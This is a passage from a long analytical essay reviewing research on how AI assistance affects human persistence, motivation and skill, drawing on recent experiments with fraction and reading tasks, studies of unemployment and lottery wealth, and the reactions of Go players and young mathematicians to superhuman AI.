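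Something other than motivation could explain the result, since someone who has found nothing new for an hour may fail to recognise a defect when one appears, however hard they are trying. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the result reaches the usual threshold only if the researchers assume in advance that working with a robot cannot make people better at spotting defects. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, people filling gift bags with cotton balls did just as well alongside a robot as alone, though they tended to say they had tried less. Neither the recruiter experiment nor the circuit-board experiment seems to have been directly replicated.

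If the students did become less attentive, a manager who tracked hours worked or boards inspected would not have noticed. A better check is to plant a few known defects among the boards and count how many the inspectors find. Paying a bonus for each defect found would also show whether their attention returns when it is rewarded.

### When low effort becomes loss of drive

The student with the free answer should start writing programs again once her teacher takes AI away, because doing the exercise is worth 38 points and skipping it is worth nothing. If she still skips it, one of the numbers must have changed. Years without practice may have reduced her chance of success from 80% to 10%, in which case the exercise would be worth −4 points and she would be right to skip it. She would then have lost ability, or at least confidence. If instead her chance of success is the same, but an evening's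 work now feels so unpleasant that she counts it as a loss of 110 points rather than 50, she has lost drive.

A teacher could tell these apart by giving her an equally long exercise that she knows she can finish. If low ability or confidence was the problem, the exercise is worth 50 points to her and she will do it. If effort itself has become too burdensome, it is worth −10 and she will skip it too. The teacher could then raise the reward until the student starts. How much more reward she needs than before is a rough measure of how much drive she has lost.

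Such a test also needs a comparison group of similar people who never had AI, since enthusiasm for homework can fade for other reasons. It must last long enough for any annoyance at losing a familiar tool to wear off. The trials by Liu and colleagues in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) had a comparison group, and people gave up on more problems after losing their AI assistant. But participants were told in the instructions that their pay did not depend on correct answers, and Glessmer objects that they had little reason to keep trying.

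Researchers could run a better test on the chess platform by removing the button for a month, keeping the bonuses the same and counting how many training games each player chose to play. If the players who used to have the button soon played as often as the others, they had played less only because the button was available. If they kept playing about a quarter fewer games, even against opponents they could beat and for bonuses that once attracted them, they had probably lost some of their motivation.

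## How help from AI affects persistence and interest afterwards

The chess players who played fewer games could still get AI help by pressing a button. Researchers have to remove the AI to measure the effects that remain after people use it. Liu, Christian, Dumbalska, Bakker and Dubey did this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

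### Three experiments that took the AI away

In Experiment 1, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, about half had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The assistant had the solution to each problem, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". They lost access to the assistant for the last three problems, which were the same for everyone. The instructions had mentioned that it would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. Anyone could skip a problem with a click, and everyone earned $2.60 regardless of how well they did.

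Liu and colleagues repeated this in Experiment 2 with 667 people and a better design. In Experiment 3, they gave 201 people pairs of short texts with multiple-choice questions. They counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

| Final three problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
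|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (fractions) | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2 (fractions) | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3 (reading) | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems and skipped more in all three experiments. All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for skipping in Experiment 2, where the gap of three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

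Experiment 1 probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had AI, since people with AI could copy the answers even if they could not do fractions. The group that worked alone therefore lost many of its weakest members. In Experiment 2, the researchers decided whom to leave out using a short test taken before anyone had AI, and excluded about 12% of each group. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 points in Experiment 1 to six in Experiment 2.

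In Experiment 2, people without AI had a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared before the final problems, so both groups lost some help. This makes Experiment 2 the best guide to the size of the effect. But in both fraction experiments, the first final problem was identical to one everyone had already seen, so people who had worked it out themselves may have remembered how.

The difference in skip rates in Experiment 3 is statistically clear but based on few skips. The 85 people who had used AI faced three final problems each, so their 8% skip rate amounts to about 20 skips, compared with two or three in the comparison group. When Liu and colleagues removed the two AI users with the lowest scores as a check, the AI users' skip rate fell to 6%, still well above the comparison group's 1%.

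### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of Experiment 2, people who had been given AI reported how they had used it.

| Use of AI | People | Solved at the end | Change since the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | −10 points |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 points |
| Had it but did not use it | 37 | 89% | +11 points |
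| Never had it | 277 | 77% | +1 point |

People who took answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% of those who took hints and 7% of those who never had AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so these figures don't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. The 37 people who ignored the assistant practised without AI, just like the comparison group, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start. The groups had similar scores on the first test, but that test had only three easy problems and could have missed real differences. People who asked for answers may likewise have cared less about fractions to begin with.

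*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 250 people who solved Connect Four or Othello puzzles with AI and then without it. Those who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to play better afterwards (correlation 0.36), and those who asked directly for a move tended to play worse (−0.22). These participants also chose for themselves how to use the AI.

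Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer people towards one kind of help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reviewed six of them, including the Turkish trial with a chatbot that withheld answers. In four of the six, steering learners towards doing more of the thinking raised their later test scores. So the type of help seems to affect what people learn. It is less certain whether it affects how soon they give up, because test scores depend on both skill and persistence.

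### How much of the gap comes from not trying

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so the solve rate is the share of problems people attempted multiplied by their accuracy on those problems. Liu and colleagues did not separate the two, but readers can do so from the published averages. In Experiment 1, people who had used AI attempted 80% of the problems and got 71% of those right, for a solve rate of 57%. People who never had AI attempted 89% and got 82% of those right, for a solve rate of 73%.

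Attempting fewer problems accounts for 6.9 points, or 43%, of the 16-point gap between the AI users and the others, and lower accuracy accounts for the rest. The 6.9 points is the average of two estimates, taken before rounding. The AI users, with their own accuracy, would have scored about 6 points higher if they had attempted as many problems as the others, and the others would have scored about 7 points lower if they had attempted as few as the AI users.

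| | After AI (attempted × accuracy) | Never had AI (attempted × accuracy) | Share of the gap from attempting fewer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.80 × 0.71 | 0.89 × 0.82 | 43% |
| Experiment 2 | 0.90 × 0.79 | 0.93 × 0.83 | 40% |
| Experiment 3 | 0.92 × 0.83 | 0.99 × 0.90 | 46% |

The three shares are less consistent than they look. In Experiment 2, the gaps are so small that, given rounding in the published figures, the share could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds, and the difference in skipping may not be real. In Experiment 3, a correct guess within five seconds may have counted as both skipped and solved, which would make the split slightly inaccurate.

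Skipping may also partly reflect lost ability, so the results don't show that 40% of the harm was to motivation and 60% to ability. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a clear measure of motivation, "independent of ability", because a wrong answer brought no penalty. But working out a fraction takes effort even when a mistake carries no penalty, and people have less reason to make that effort if they expect to fail, as expectancy-value theory predicts. In Experiment 2, even people who never had AI had a skip rate 6 percentage points higher on the final problems than on the easier ones at the start. Some of them may have been tired, but the difficulty probably put people off too. Someone who has learnt less from practice would find the same problems harder, and so may skip more of them.

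People also tend to skip the problems they would have got wrong, but the split assumes they would have solved skipped problems as often as the ones they attempted. If they would have solved skipped problems only half as often, the share for Experiment 1 falls from 43% to about 22%.

Low effort can also cause errors. Someone who was fed up could type a careless answer instead of clicking "skip", and the split would count that as an attempt with poor accuracy. Motivation could therefore account for more than 40% of the gap or for less.

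Glessmer objects that people had little reason to keep trying. This was true of both groups, so it cannot explain why one group skipped more. But with nothing at stake except a request to do their best, a little annoyance at losing the assistant might be enough to make someone click "skip", so the extra skipping does not show a loss of drive.

### Paying people after the AI has gone

One experiment paid people for correct answers after they had used AI. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 adults puzzles that involved using logical clues to put six objects in order. Everyone first worked alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, two-thirds of them could buy hints, and then everyone worked alone again. Each hint revealed one object's position and subtracted either 0.1 or 0.18 points from a score that determined the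 person's bonus. In the last stage, every solved puzzle earned 18 cents.

With this money at stake, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly in the last stage. People who had been able to buy cheap hints took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who never had AI and 87 for those offered expensive hints. They do not seem to have given up, since they worked longer and got as much right. Having had less practice seems a more likely explanation, although a wandering mind can also slow someone down.

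The experiment also suggests that working alone matters more than avoiding AI. People improved more if they spent a larger share of their time on a puzzle before asking for help, while the number of hints they bought made no difference.

But Wu, Belem and colleagues paid everyone for correct answers, so the experiment cannot show what people would have done without a reward. About 40% of those who could buy hints never did, and a hint gave one position out of six, which is much less help than a complete answer.

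A decisive experiment would randomly assign half the participants to practise with AI and half without. The researchers would then take the AI away and, without warning, offer a randomly chosen half of each group a dollar for every correct answer.

If the money made former AI users do as well as the others, they had lacked only an incentive. If they stopped skipping problems but still solved fewer, they had learnt less. If they kept skipping, they might lack drive, confidence or enough skill to make trying worthwhile. Adding some unrelated problems, on which practice with fractions gives no advantage, would show whether they also gave up on work they could do as well as anyone else.

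Judging by how much scores varied in Experiment 2, such an experiment would need roughly 4,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of pay, even if pay closed the whole six-point gap.

### Better work, then less interest

People can keep working after they have lost interest, so skipping is a poor measure of how they feel. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 3,562 people directly about their feelings in four online experiments, reported in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. The tasks resembled office work, such as writing a Facebook post, drafting an email and reviewing a subordinate's performance (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). Some people used ChatGPT on one task and then did another alone, while others did both alone.

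People did better work with AI, but the advantage disappeared on the next task. According to the researchers' article for managers, republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership as *Research*, people who switched from AI to working alone reported an average of 11% less intrinsic motivation and 20% more boredom. Those who never had AI felt much the same throughout. On a seven-point scale, an 11% drop would take someone from 5 to about 4.5.

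The loss of interest is modest and might not make anyone work less. It may not be specific to AI either. In the design Braun describes, only the AI users changed their way of working from one task to the next. Someone who had just lost the help of a good colleague might also find the next email dull. A third group that worked with another person first and then alone would help show how much of the boredom comes from AI.

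Wu and colleagues also found that people felt less in control while they worked with AI, and more in control again when they went back to working alone. This is harder to explain, because they also became more bored when they made that switch.

### Why more control did not bring more interest

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is a leading account of intrinsic motivation. It holds that people stay interested in an activity when it meets three needs: autonomy (feeling that they act by their own choice), competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a report on a research workshop, summarises Langer's argument that people meet these needs partly by gathering and judging knowledge for themselves. If so, depending heavily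 on AI puts all three at risk.

The theory can easily explain why people might lose interest while AI does much of the work. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) compared creative work done with and without AI and found that average intrinsic motivation was 4.08 with AI and 4.93 without it. Motivation by outside rewards was also lower with AI, but by less than half as much. Perhaps AI takes away more of the enjoyment of making something than of the reward for the result.

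Returning to solo work should then have revived people's interest, because it gave them back control, which is close to autonomy. Instead, they reported less interest and more boredom. Wu and colleagues write in their article for managers that AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most stimulating. This would explain boredom during the task with AI, but people did the next task alone, so it included the demanding parts again.

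One possible answer is that having too much control can make people bored. *Perceptions of Control Influence Feelings of Boredom* reports two experiments in which people felt more bored when they had either very little control or a great deal. Nothing seemed to matter to the outcome when they had very little, and they may have felt that they had nothing left to learn when they had a great deal. Someone who takes back full control of a routine email might have too much. But the people who never used AI had full control of both tasks and did not become more bored, so too much control cannot be the whole explanation.

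A loss of felt competence fits better. A person who has just seen AI produce a polished email in seconds may feel more in control when she writes her own, but less capable, because her draft seems clumsy by comparison. Researchers could check this by asking people how capable they feel before, during and after using AI.

### Why unaided work might feel harder

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people gave up sooner in their experiments. The first, which also relies on a contrast with AI, is that when AI regularly finishes tasks in seconds, people may come to expect tasks to take less time, so ordinary work begins to feel slow and tiring. Liu and colleagues compare this to people getting used to a higher income and then judging everything by it.

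Suppose a woman expects a fraction problem to take a minute. After 40 seconds, she feels on schedule. If using AI has led her to expect an answer in ten seconds, she feels stuck after the same 40 seconds and is more tempted to skip the problem. Each problem she hands to AI could also strengthen the new expectation and make her more tempted to hand over the next one.

This could also explain the boredom that Wu and colleagues found, but neither team measured people's expectations. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did, in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*. They asked 401 people to predict how long 24 simple tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists, would take, and had 836 others do them. People expected AI to save them more than a minute per task, but on average it saved no significant time. Their predictions for working alone were about right.

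If AI had already distorted people's idea of how long unaided work takes, those predictions should have been too short. People's error was also unrelated to how often they used AI. But tasks did feel easier with AI, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, even though they took as long. AI may therefore change how much effort people think a task should require, rather than how much time. Yu and colleagues did not take AI away from anyone, so they could not see whether unaided work felt harder afterwards.

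The second explanation is that people who rarely work alone never find out what they can do, so they may give up on problems they could have solved. One programming student whom Tran and colleagues interviewed expected to be more likely to succeed without AI, because they would rely on their own knowledge, but said in the same interview that they would "probably fail" without it.

AI can mislead people about how much they have learnt, but this would explain their giving up too soon only if they underrated themselves. The Turkish pupils who used an ordinary chatbot learnt less and did not notice, and people who overrate themselves should keep trying for longer. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, the students who had been allowed to use AI made the opposite mistake. They scored higher on an unaided test than those who had not, yet rated their own knowledge no higher.

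The two explanations suggest different remedies, which could also be used to test them. If people skip problems because their expectations have shifted, telling them that most others need about a minute for a problem should reduce skipping. If they skip problems because they have lost track of their own ability, showing them similar problems they recently solved by themselves should reduce it.

### Studies in which AI raises motivation

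Research on students mostly finds that AI makes them more motivated. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 42 controlled studies with 6,059 participants. On average, AI raised motivation by 0.76 standard deviations, which would make the typical student with AI more motivated than about 78% of students without it. But the results varied greatly, and almost all of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

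These studies often explain the benefit with the same theory that others use to predict harm. In one, *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity*, primary school pupils became more interested in reading when AI was part of the lesson. The researchers concluded that personal guidance gave the pupils more autonomy, that help with difficult passages made them feel more competent, and that AI-generated discussions supported relatedness. The study covered one year group at one school and did not use random assignment.

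Timing explains part of the disagreement. The average from Fang and colleagues concerns learning with AI, while Wu and colleagues measured interest in the next task without it. Both results could be true of the same student, who might find a course more interesting with AI than without it, and still find it dull to carry on alone once the AI is gone.

Which part of the work people keep also matters. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write one story alone and another with ChatGPT a day later, under randomly assigned rules. Some students could only approve or reject what the AI wrote, some came up with the ideas and outline before the AI took over, and some worked with it throughout. Students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied than the others, and all three arrangements took about the same time.

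In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 211 students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A random half could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI and earned lottery tickets for correct answers. Students who had been allowed AI scored 7 points higher and rated the study session 11% more enjoyable, although the difference in enjoyment narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

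This is nearly the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found, but the two groups of users also used AI differently. In Liu and colleagues' Experiment 2, 61% of people with the assistant used it mainly to get answers. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 61% of AI users had it only support their own work, mostly by explaining concepts, and just 9% had it do the work for them. The tasks encouraged this difference, since a fraction problem has one answer to copy, while students who expect a test on gene editing have a reason to understand it. The students could also earn money from the test, unlike the people solving fractions.

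### How long the effects last

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI and did not establish whether the effect lasts for hours or days. No trial seems to have measured persistence after a longer break. Contractor and Reyes tested their students again a week later, but they measured knowledge rather than persistence. The students who had used AI were still about 4 points ahead, a difference that could be due to chance.

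Longer studies mostly follow people who still have AI. Fang and colleagues mention a 10-week study in which students learning English with ChatGPT became less motivated than their classmates, and a seven-month study in which AI helped students stay enthusiastic. Rismanchian and colleagues found that study time dropped over the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, but this could be a sensible response to having an easier option.

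The extra skipping might disappear by the next morning, or it might build up over years of daily AI use. A simple way to start finding out would be to invite the same people back a day later and give them three more problems.

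## What people do when they need not strive or machines do better

A 15-minute experiment cannot show what happens to people who go years without needing to make an effort. No society yet depends on AI for everything, so the nearest evidence comes from people who have lived through part of such a change. Some lost their work, some received money they had not earned, and some had devoted their lives to a skill that machines came to perform better.

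### A village with time on its hands

Marienthal, a village about twenty miles south-east of Vienna, grew up around a textile factory that closed in 1929. More than two years later, a team of young researchers went to see how its people were coping. They gathered records on 478 families and detailed time sheets from 80 people, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020), a history website. By then, about three-quarters of the families lived on unemployment relief, and average income had fallen to a quarter of normal wages.

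In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel reported that people with almost unlimited free time were doing less with it, including reading less. The workers' library had added to its stock and stopped charging for loans, yet loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, and the number of volumes per reader fell from 3.23 to 1.60. Jahoda and colleagues write that the main change was a drop in the number of readers, but a halving of loans per reader would explain nearly the whole fall, so they may have counted the two figures differently.

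Cost does not explain the decline in newspaper reading either. The Social Democrats' serious daily lost 60% of its subscribers in the village between 1927 and 1930, although unemployed people could buy it for four groschen. A lighter paper with the same politics cost ten groschen and lost only 27%. Villagers also let the park they had been proud of grow wild, although looking after it would have taken little more than time.

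They still responded to some rewards. Political and singing clubs lost between a third and nearly two-thirds of their members, but the cycling club, which helped with insurance, lost none. The cremation society, which spared families a sudden funeral bill, grew by 19%.

Near the end of their stay, the researchers noticed how slowly the men crossed the main street. They hid behind a window, counted how often 100 people stopped, and used a watch to time about 50 others who walked a reasonable distance without stopping.

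| On the main street | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at least twice | 46 of 68 | 5 of 32 |
| Walked at about 3 miles per hour | 7 of 33 | 10 of 17 |
| Walked at about 2 miles per hour | 18 of 33 | 4 of 17 |

On these figures the men averaged about 2.3 miles per hour and the women about 2.7. Nobody had timed the same people before the factory closed, so the table cannot show that the men had slowed. Men and women may also have walked at different speeds in any village. The library records are better evidence of change because they start before the closure.

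The time sheets show some of what the men did instead. One 33-year-old woke his sons for school, fetched wood and water, and went into the field to avoid his wife's question about what to cook. His entry for the next hour was "In the meantime midday comes around." Of 100 men, 35 spent the morning idle and 41 spent the afternoon idle, not counting those who played cards in the Workmen's Club.

### What people do with secure money

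Unlike the families of Marienthal, who lost their work and most of their income together, lottery winners gain income and can keep their jobs. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, compared Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Most winners kept working, but they earned less afterwards, by about 1% of the prize each year, or roughly 11,000 kronor for a prize of a million. The drop came soon after the win, lasted for years and was similar for men and women and for young and old.

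The winners do not seem to have become listless, either. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), a later study of Swedish winners by Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, found that winners of large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes an American trial among people on low incomes, whom lottery players do not represent well. The trial randomly chose 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the others, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. The money did not lead people to better jobs or, on the whole,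 to more education, although some of the younger ones may have studied more.

An hour or two a week is at most about a quarter of an hour a day. The American result will disappoint anyone who hoped that free money would lead to much more study and enterprise, but it is nothing like what happened in Marienthal.

Both studies are a limited guide to the effects of AI. The winners and the trial participants needed their wages less, but an hour of work still paid as much as before. AI might reduce both the need for wages and the reward for work. If an AI system could do a shift better for less, a person might earn nothing by working it. The American trial participants also knew that their payments would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep jobs they might want later.

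### What did the damage in Marienthal

Marienthal is a poor example of people becoming idle because they have everything they need, like the passengers in *WALL-E*. The villagers were in greater need than ever. One seven-year-old missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. If the men did little, the cause has to be poverty, the loss of anything purposeful to do, or both.

There is good evidence that poverty played a part. The researchers sorted about a hundred families by attitude into unbroken, resigned, despairing and apathetic. Attitude closely followed income, as the sociologist Christian Fleck explains in his introduction to the book by Jahoda and colleagues. Unbroken families had around 34 schillings a month per person, adjusted for age, while despairing and apathetic families had between 19 and 25. Hunger can also make people slow and weak. The village's wrestlers, who were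 used to winning, could not field a full team at the district championship. But relief payments ran out after a time, so the poorest families had often been out of work the longest, and the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of poverty from the effects of having no work to do.

Comparing husbands with wives better separates the effect of losing work from the effect of poverty, because they lived on the same money. The women's days were full, since they had to run a household on a quarter of its former budget. They got up, cooked, mended and put children to bed at fixed hours, while their husbands turned up late for lunch. Jahoda and colleagues describe the women as unpaid but not really unemployed. Poverty alone therefore cannot explain the men's idleness. The comparison is imperfect, since the women had worked both at the factory and at home and had lost only the factory job. Many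 wanted that job back, even though they used to do the housework late at night after an eight-hour shift. Several said they missed the company as well as the money.

Some of the men's idleness was a reasonable response to the rules. Anyone caught doing casual work could lose relief for a long time, and neighbours informed on each other. The authorities received nine such reports from Marienthal in 1928–29 and 28 in 1930–31, of which 21 proved unfounded. Looking for a proper job was no longer worthwhile either. One man sent 130 applications in his first months of unemployment and none in the year the researchers met him, when he was more worried about the cost of stamps. In both cases the men had lost an incentive, and a reopened factory might have brought their effort back quickly.

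The library and the park are harder to explain this way, because villagers had never been paid to use one or tend the other. Lost purpose, made worse by poverty, seems the most likely cause. Jahoda came to a similar view when she went back late in 1933. Although she strongly opposed Austria's new authoritarian government, she argued for its work scheme for the unemployed because she believed only work of some kind could counter their resignation. She knew the village well, but nobody had tested her judgement.

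None of these cases is a community with plenty of money and no useful work, which is what a society would become if AI did everything and people shared the proceeds. The Swedes and the Americans had money and could still work, and the men of Marienthal had neither money nor work.

### Go and chess after the machines won

People can keep their income and occupation even when a machine does the job better. Professional players of Go, a board game about surrounding territory, have been in this position since March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he had no longer been able to enjoy the game.

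Lee could still play, and tournaments still paid people for beating other people, so lost ability and lost incentives explain little of his loss of interest. He seems to have lost interest because he had wanted to be the best player, and being the best human no longer made him that. But this is only one case, and he was also in a long dispute with the Korean Go association. Champions can also tire of a game for reasons unrelated to machines. Magnus Carlsen gave up his world chess title in 2022 because he did not feel motivated to play another human challenger for it.

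Other Go professionals got better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any human to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's choice. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these were better than earlier novel moves.

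Part of this improvement may come from memorization. Players can learn the openings a program plays most often, and a program that scores human moves will give higher scores to moves like its own. But learning openings takes work that people who had given up would not have done. A more serious problem is that the data include only people who were still playing. Once Lee retired, his moves no longer counted in the average. The quality of play can therefore rise while some players lose motivation and quit, and the study does not measure how many did.

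In December 2022, 25 years after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members. This makes it hard to believe that people lose interest in a game just because a machine plays it better. The figure does not show that strong machines made chess more popular, because the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* helped a lot to attract members, and many of those registered hardly play.

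Unlike most work, both games forbid players from consulting a program during tournaments, so every move still depends on the person who makes it. Spectators still want to know which human will win, just as people kept running races after cars were invented. The chess-club players who could get the best move by pressing a button had no such rule while they trained, and they played fewer games. A machine that plays better elsewhere discourages players less than one that can choose their next move for them.

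### Seventy per cent of young mathematicians

Research mathematicians are allowed to ask a machine for the next step, and in 2026 AI began to solve problems that they had worked on for decades. That autumn, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reported a survey of 268 people from nearly 60 institutions. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months. The other figures below come from *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), a commentary that quotes the survey's charts.

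| Subject of the question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research, as a result of AI | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenure-track job (one that can become permanent) | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Nobody tested the respondents' mathematics, but lost ability is an unlikely explanation. Trained researchers do not forget their subject in two months, and one respondent who avoided AI altogether to protect their own development still found it "incredibly demotivating". A few did fear for their skills. One had started asking AI to explain difficult arguments and found it harder each time to work through the next one unaided.

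Nobody knows yet how many will actually leave. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They circulated it through colleagues, department mailing lists and conference chat groups, so people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to reply. Opinion was also changing fast, and almost all the answers arrived before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems. All the answers came before the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

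### Lost interest or fear for jobs

A student who wants to leave because there will be no jobs has lost an incentive, and more jobs would bring the student back. A student who no longer finds the work worth doing would leave even if there were jobs. The multiple-choice answers don't distinguish between these reasons, but the free-response answers, about half of which Brandenberger and colleagues published, include many examples of both.

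Respondents often mention money and credit. One imagined a university administrator choosing between giving a professor 2,000 dollars' worth of AI use and paying a postdoc 40,000 dollars a year. Another had already dropped at least two projects because an AI system might solve the problem after the researcher had spent two months on it. This is expectancy-value reasoning much like that of the student with the free answer, except that somebody else's AI lowers the value of the work.

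Other people said the work itself had become less appealing. One doubted they would want to stay in a "maximum AI" version of mathematics even if they could compete in it. Another had used AI to settle several research questions and was excited to see the answers, but missed the struggle, which had been fun and had led to deeper understanding.

In their survey, Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if its main creative task became "proof digestion", which means explaining and absorbing a proof after a computer has confirmed it, for instance through talks, survey articles and textbooks. More than half said no, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. The question assumes that such a career would exist, so interest in the work seems to matter, not only job prospects. However, some respondents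 may not have accepted that assumption. One could not imagine anyone paying for proof digestion on a large scale.

It is odd that so many refused. When asked what they liked most about mathematics, respondents chose understanding an area deeply and creating or appreciating beauty more often than solving problems, DeepTech reports, and digesting a proof is a way of understanding it. A possible reason comes from a respondent who compared an AI-generated proof to a bridge between two mountain tops. Every plank is solid, but someone who has never climbed through the valley does not know why the bridge had to be there. On this view, people come to understand a result by looking for it, and reading the finished proof is a weak substitute. But another respondent had only ever wanted to know the answer, however it was found, and a third saw no logic in giving up a beautiful subject because a machine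 is better at it.

Established mathematicians offer a rough comparison, because they have little reason to fear for their jobs. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone at his stage of career, and he has used it to prove new theorems. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, published by Understanding AI, draws on interviews in Philadelphia with more than 20 mathematicians, from professors to new graduate students. The reporter was surprised that many of them were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future. This suggests that worry about jobs is an important part of the trouble. But professors have already made their names, and the interviews took place before the most unsettling results of the autumn.

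Politics may also have contributed. According to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026), a third of young scientists who had planned academic careers changed their minds in the spring of 2025, when the US government was tightening policy on science funding and foreign students. Most of the mathematicians were in the United States, and the question about staying in the field did not mention AI. But that question asked about the last couple of months, so a policy change from the year before is a less likely cause. The question about motivation named AI directly.

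Fear for jobs and loss of interest probably both contribute here, in unknown proportions. A follow-up survey could help separate them by asking a random half of respondents to imagine having a permanent post with a free choice of problems, and then asking everyone how much research they expect to be doing five years from now. If that half expected to do as much as they do now, fear for jobs would account for most of the problem.

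### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists in other fields report almost the opposite experience. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Unlike the men of Marienthal, they had work to do with the extra time, and they put most of it back into research.

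About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about a quarter who said it had shrunk. A growing backlog is an awkward measure of drive, because it could mean that scientists are more curious or that AI produces ideas faster than anyone can use them. Codreanu said in an interview (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that his team had not looked at how good the hypotheses were. The backlog does at least show that these researchers have not run out of things to do. Most of them thought that AI had made research in their field more ambitious, although about half said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work.

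The scientists surveyed may be more positive than scientists in general. Codreanu and colleagues recruited them through online panels, and Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that these may have attracted frequent users of AI. Several of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI. People who have been put off science are also less likely to be in a survey of working scientists, just as retired Go players are missing from the record of recent games.

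Even so, the contrast with mathematics has a plausible explanation. A computer can check a proof, but somebody has to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and see whether it works. About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. AI had sped up part of their work and increased the need for the rest. Mathematicians, by contrast, face a system that may do the whole job, from first idea to verified proof.

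Scientists also keep a good deal of control over what they study. In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that people developing a specific research question usually brought the idea themselves and had AI refine or judge it. When they were still looking for a direction, they often asked AI what to investigate. If they came to rely on AI for specific research questions too, they might use their laboratories to test its ideas, and some would probably dislike that, as the mathematicians dislike proof digestion.

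### When people keep trying

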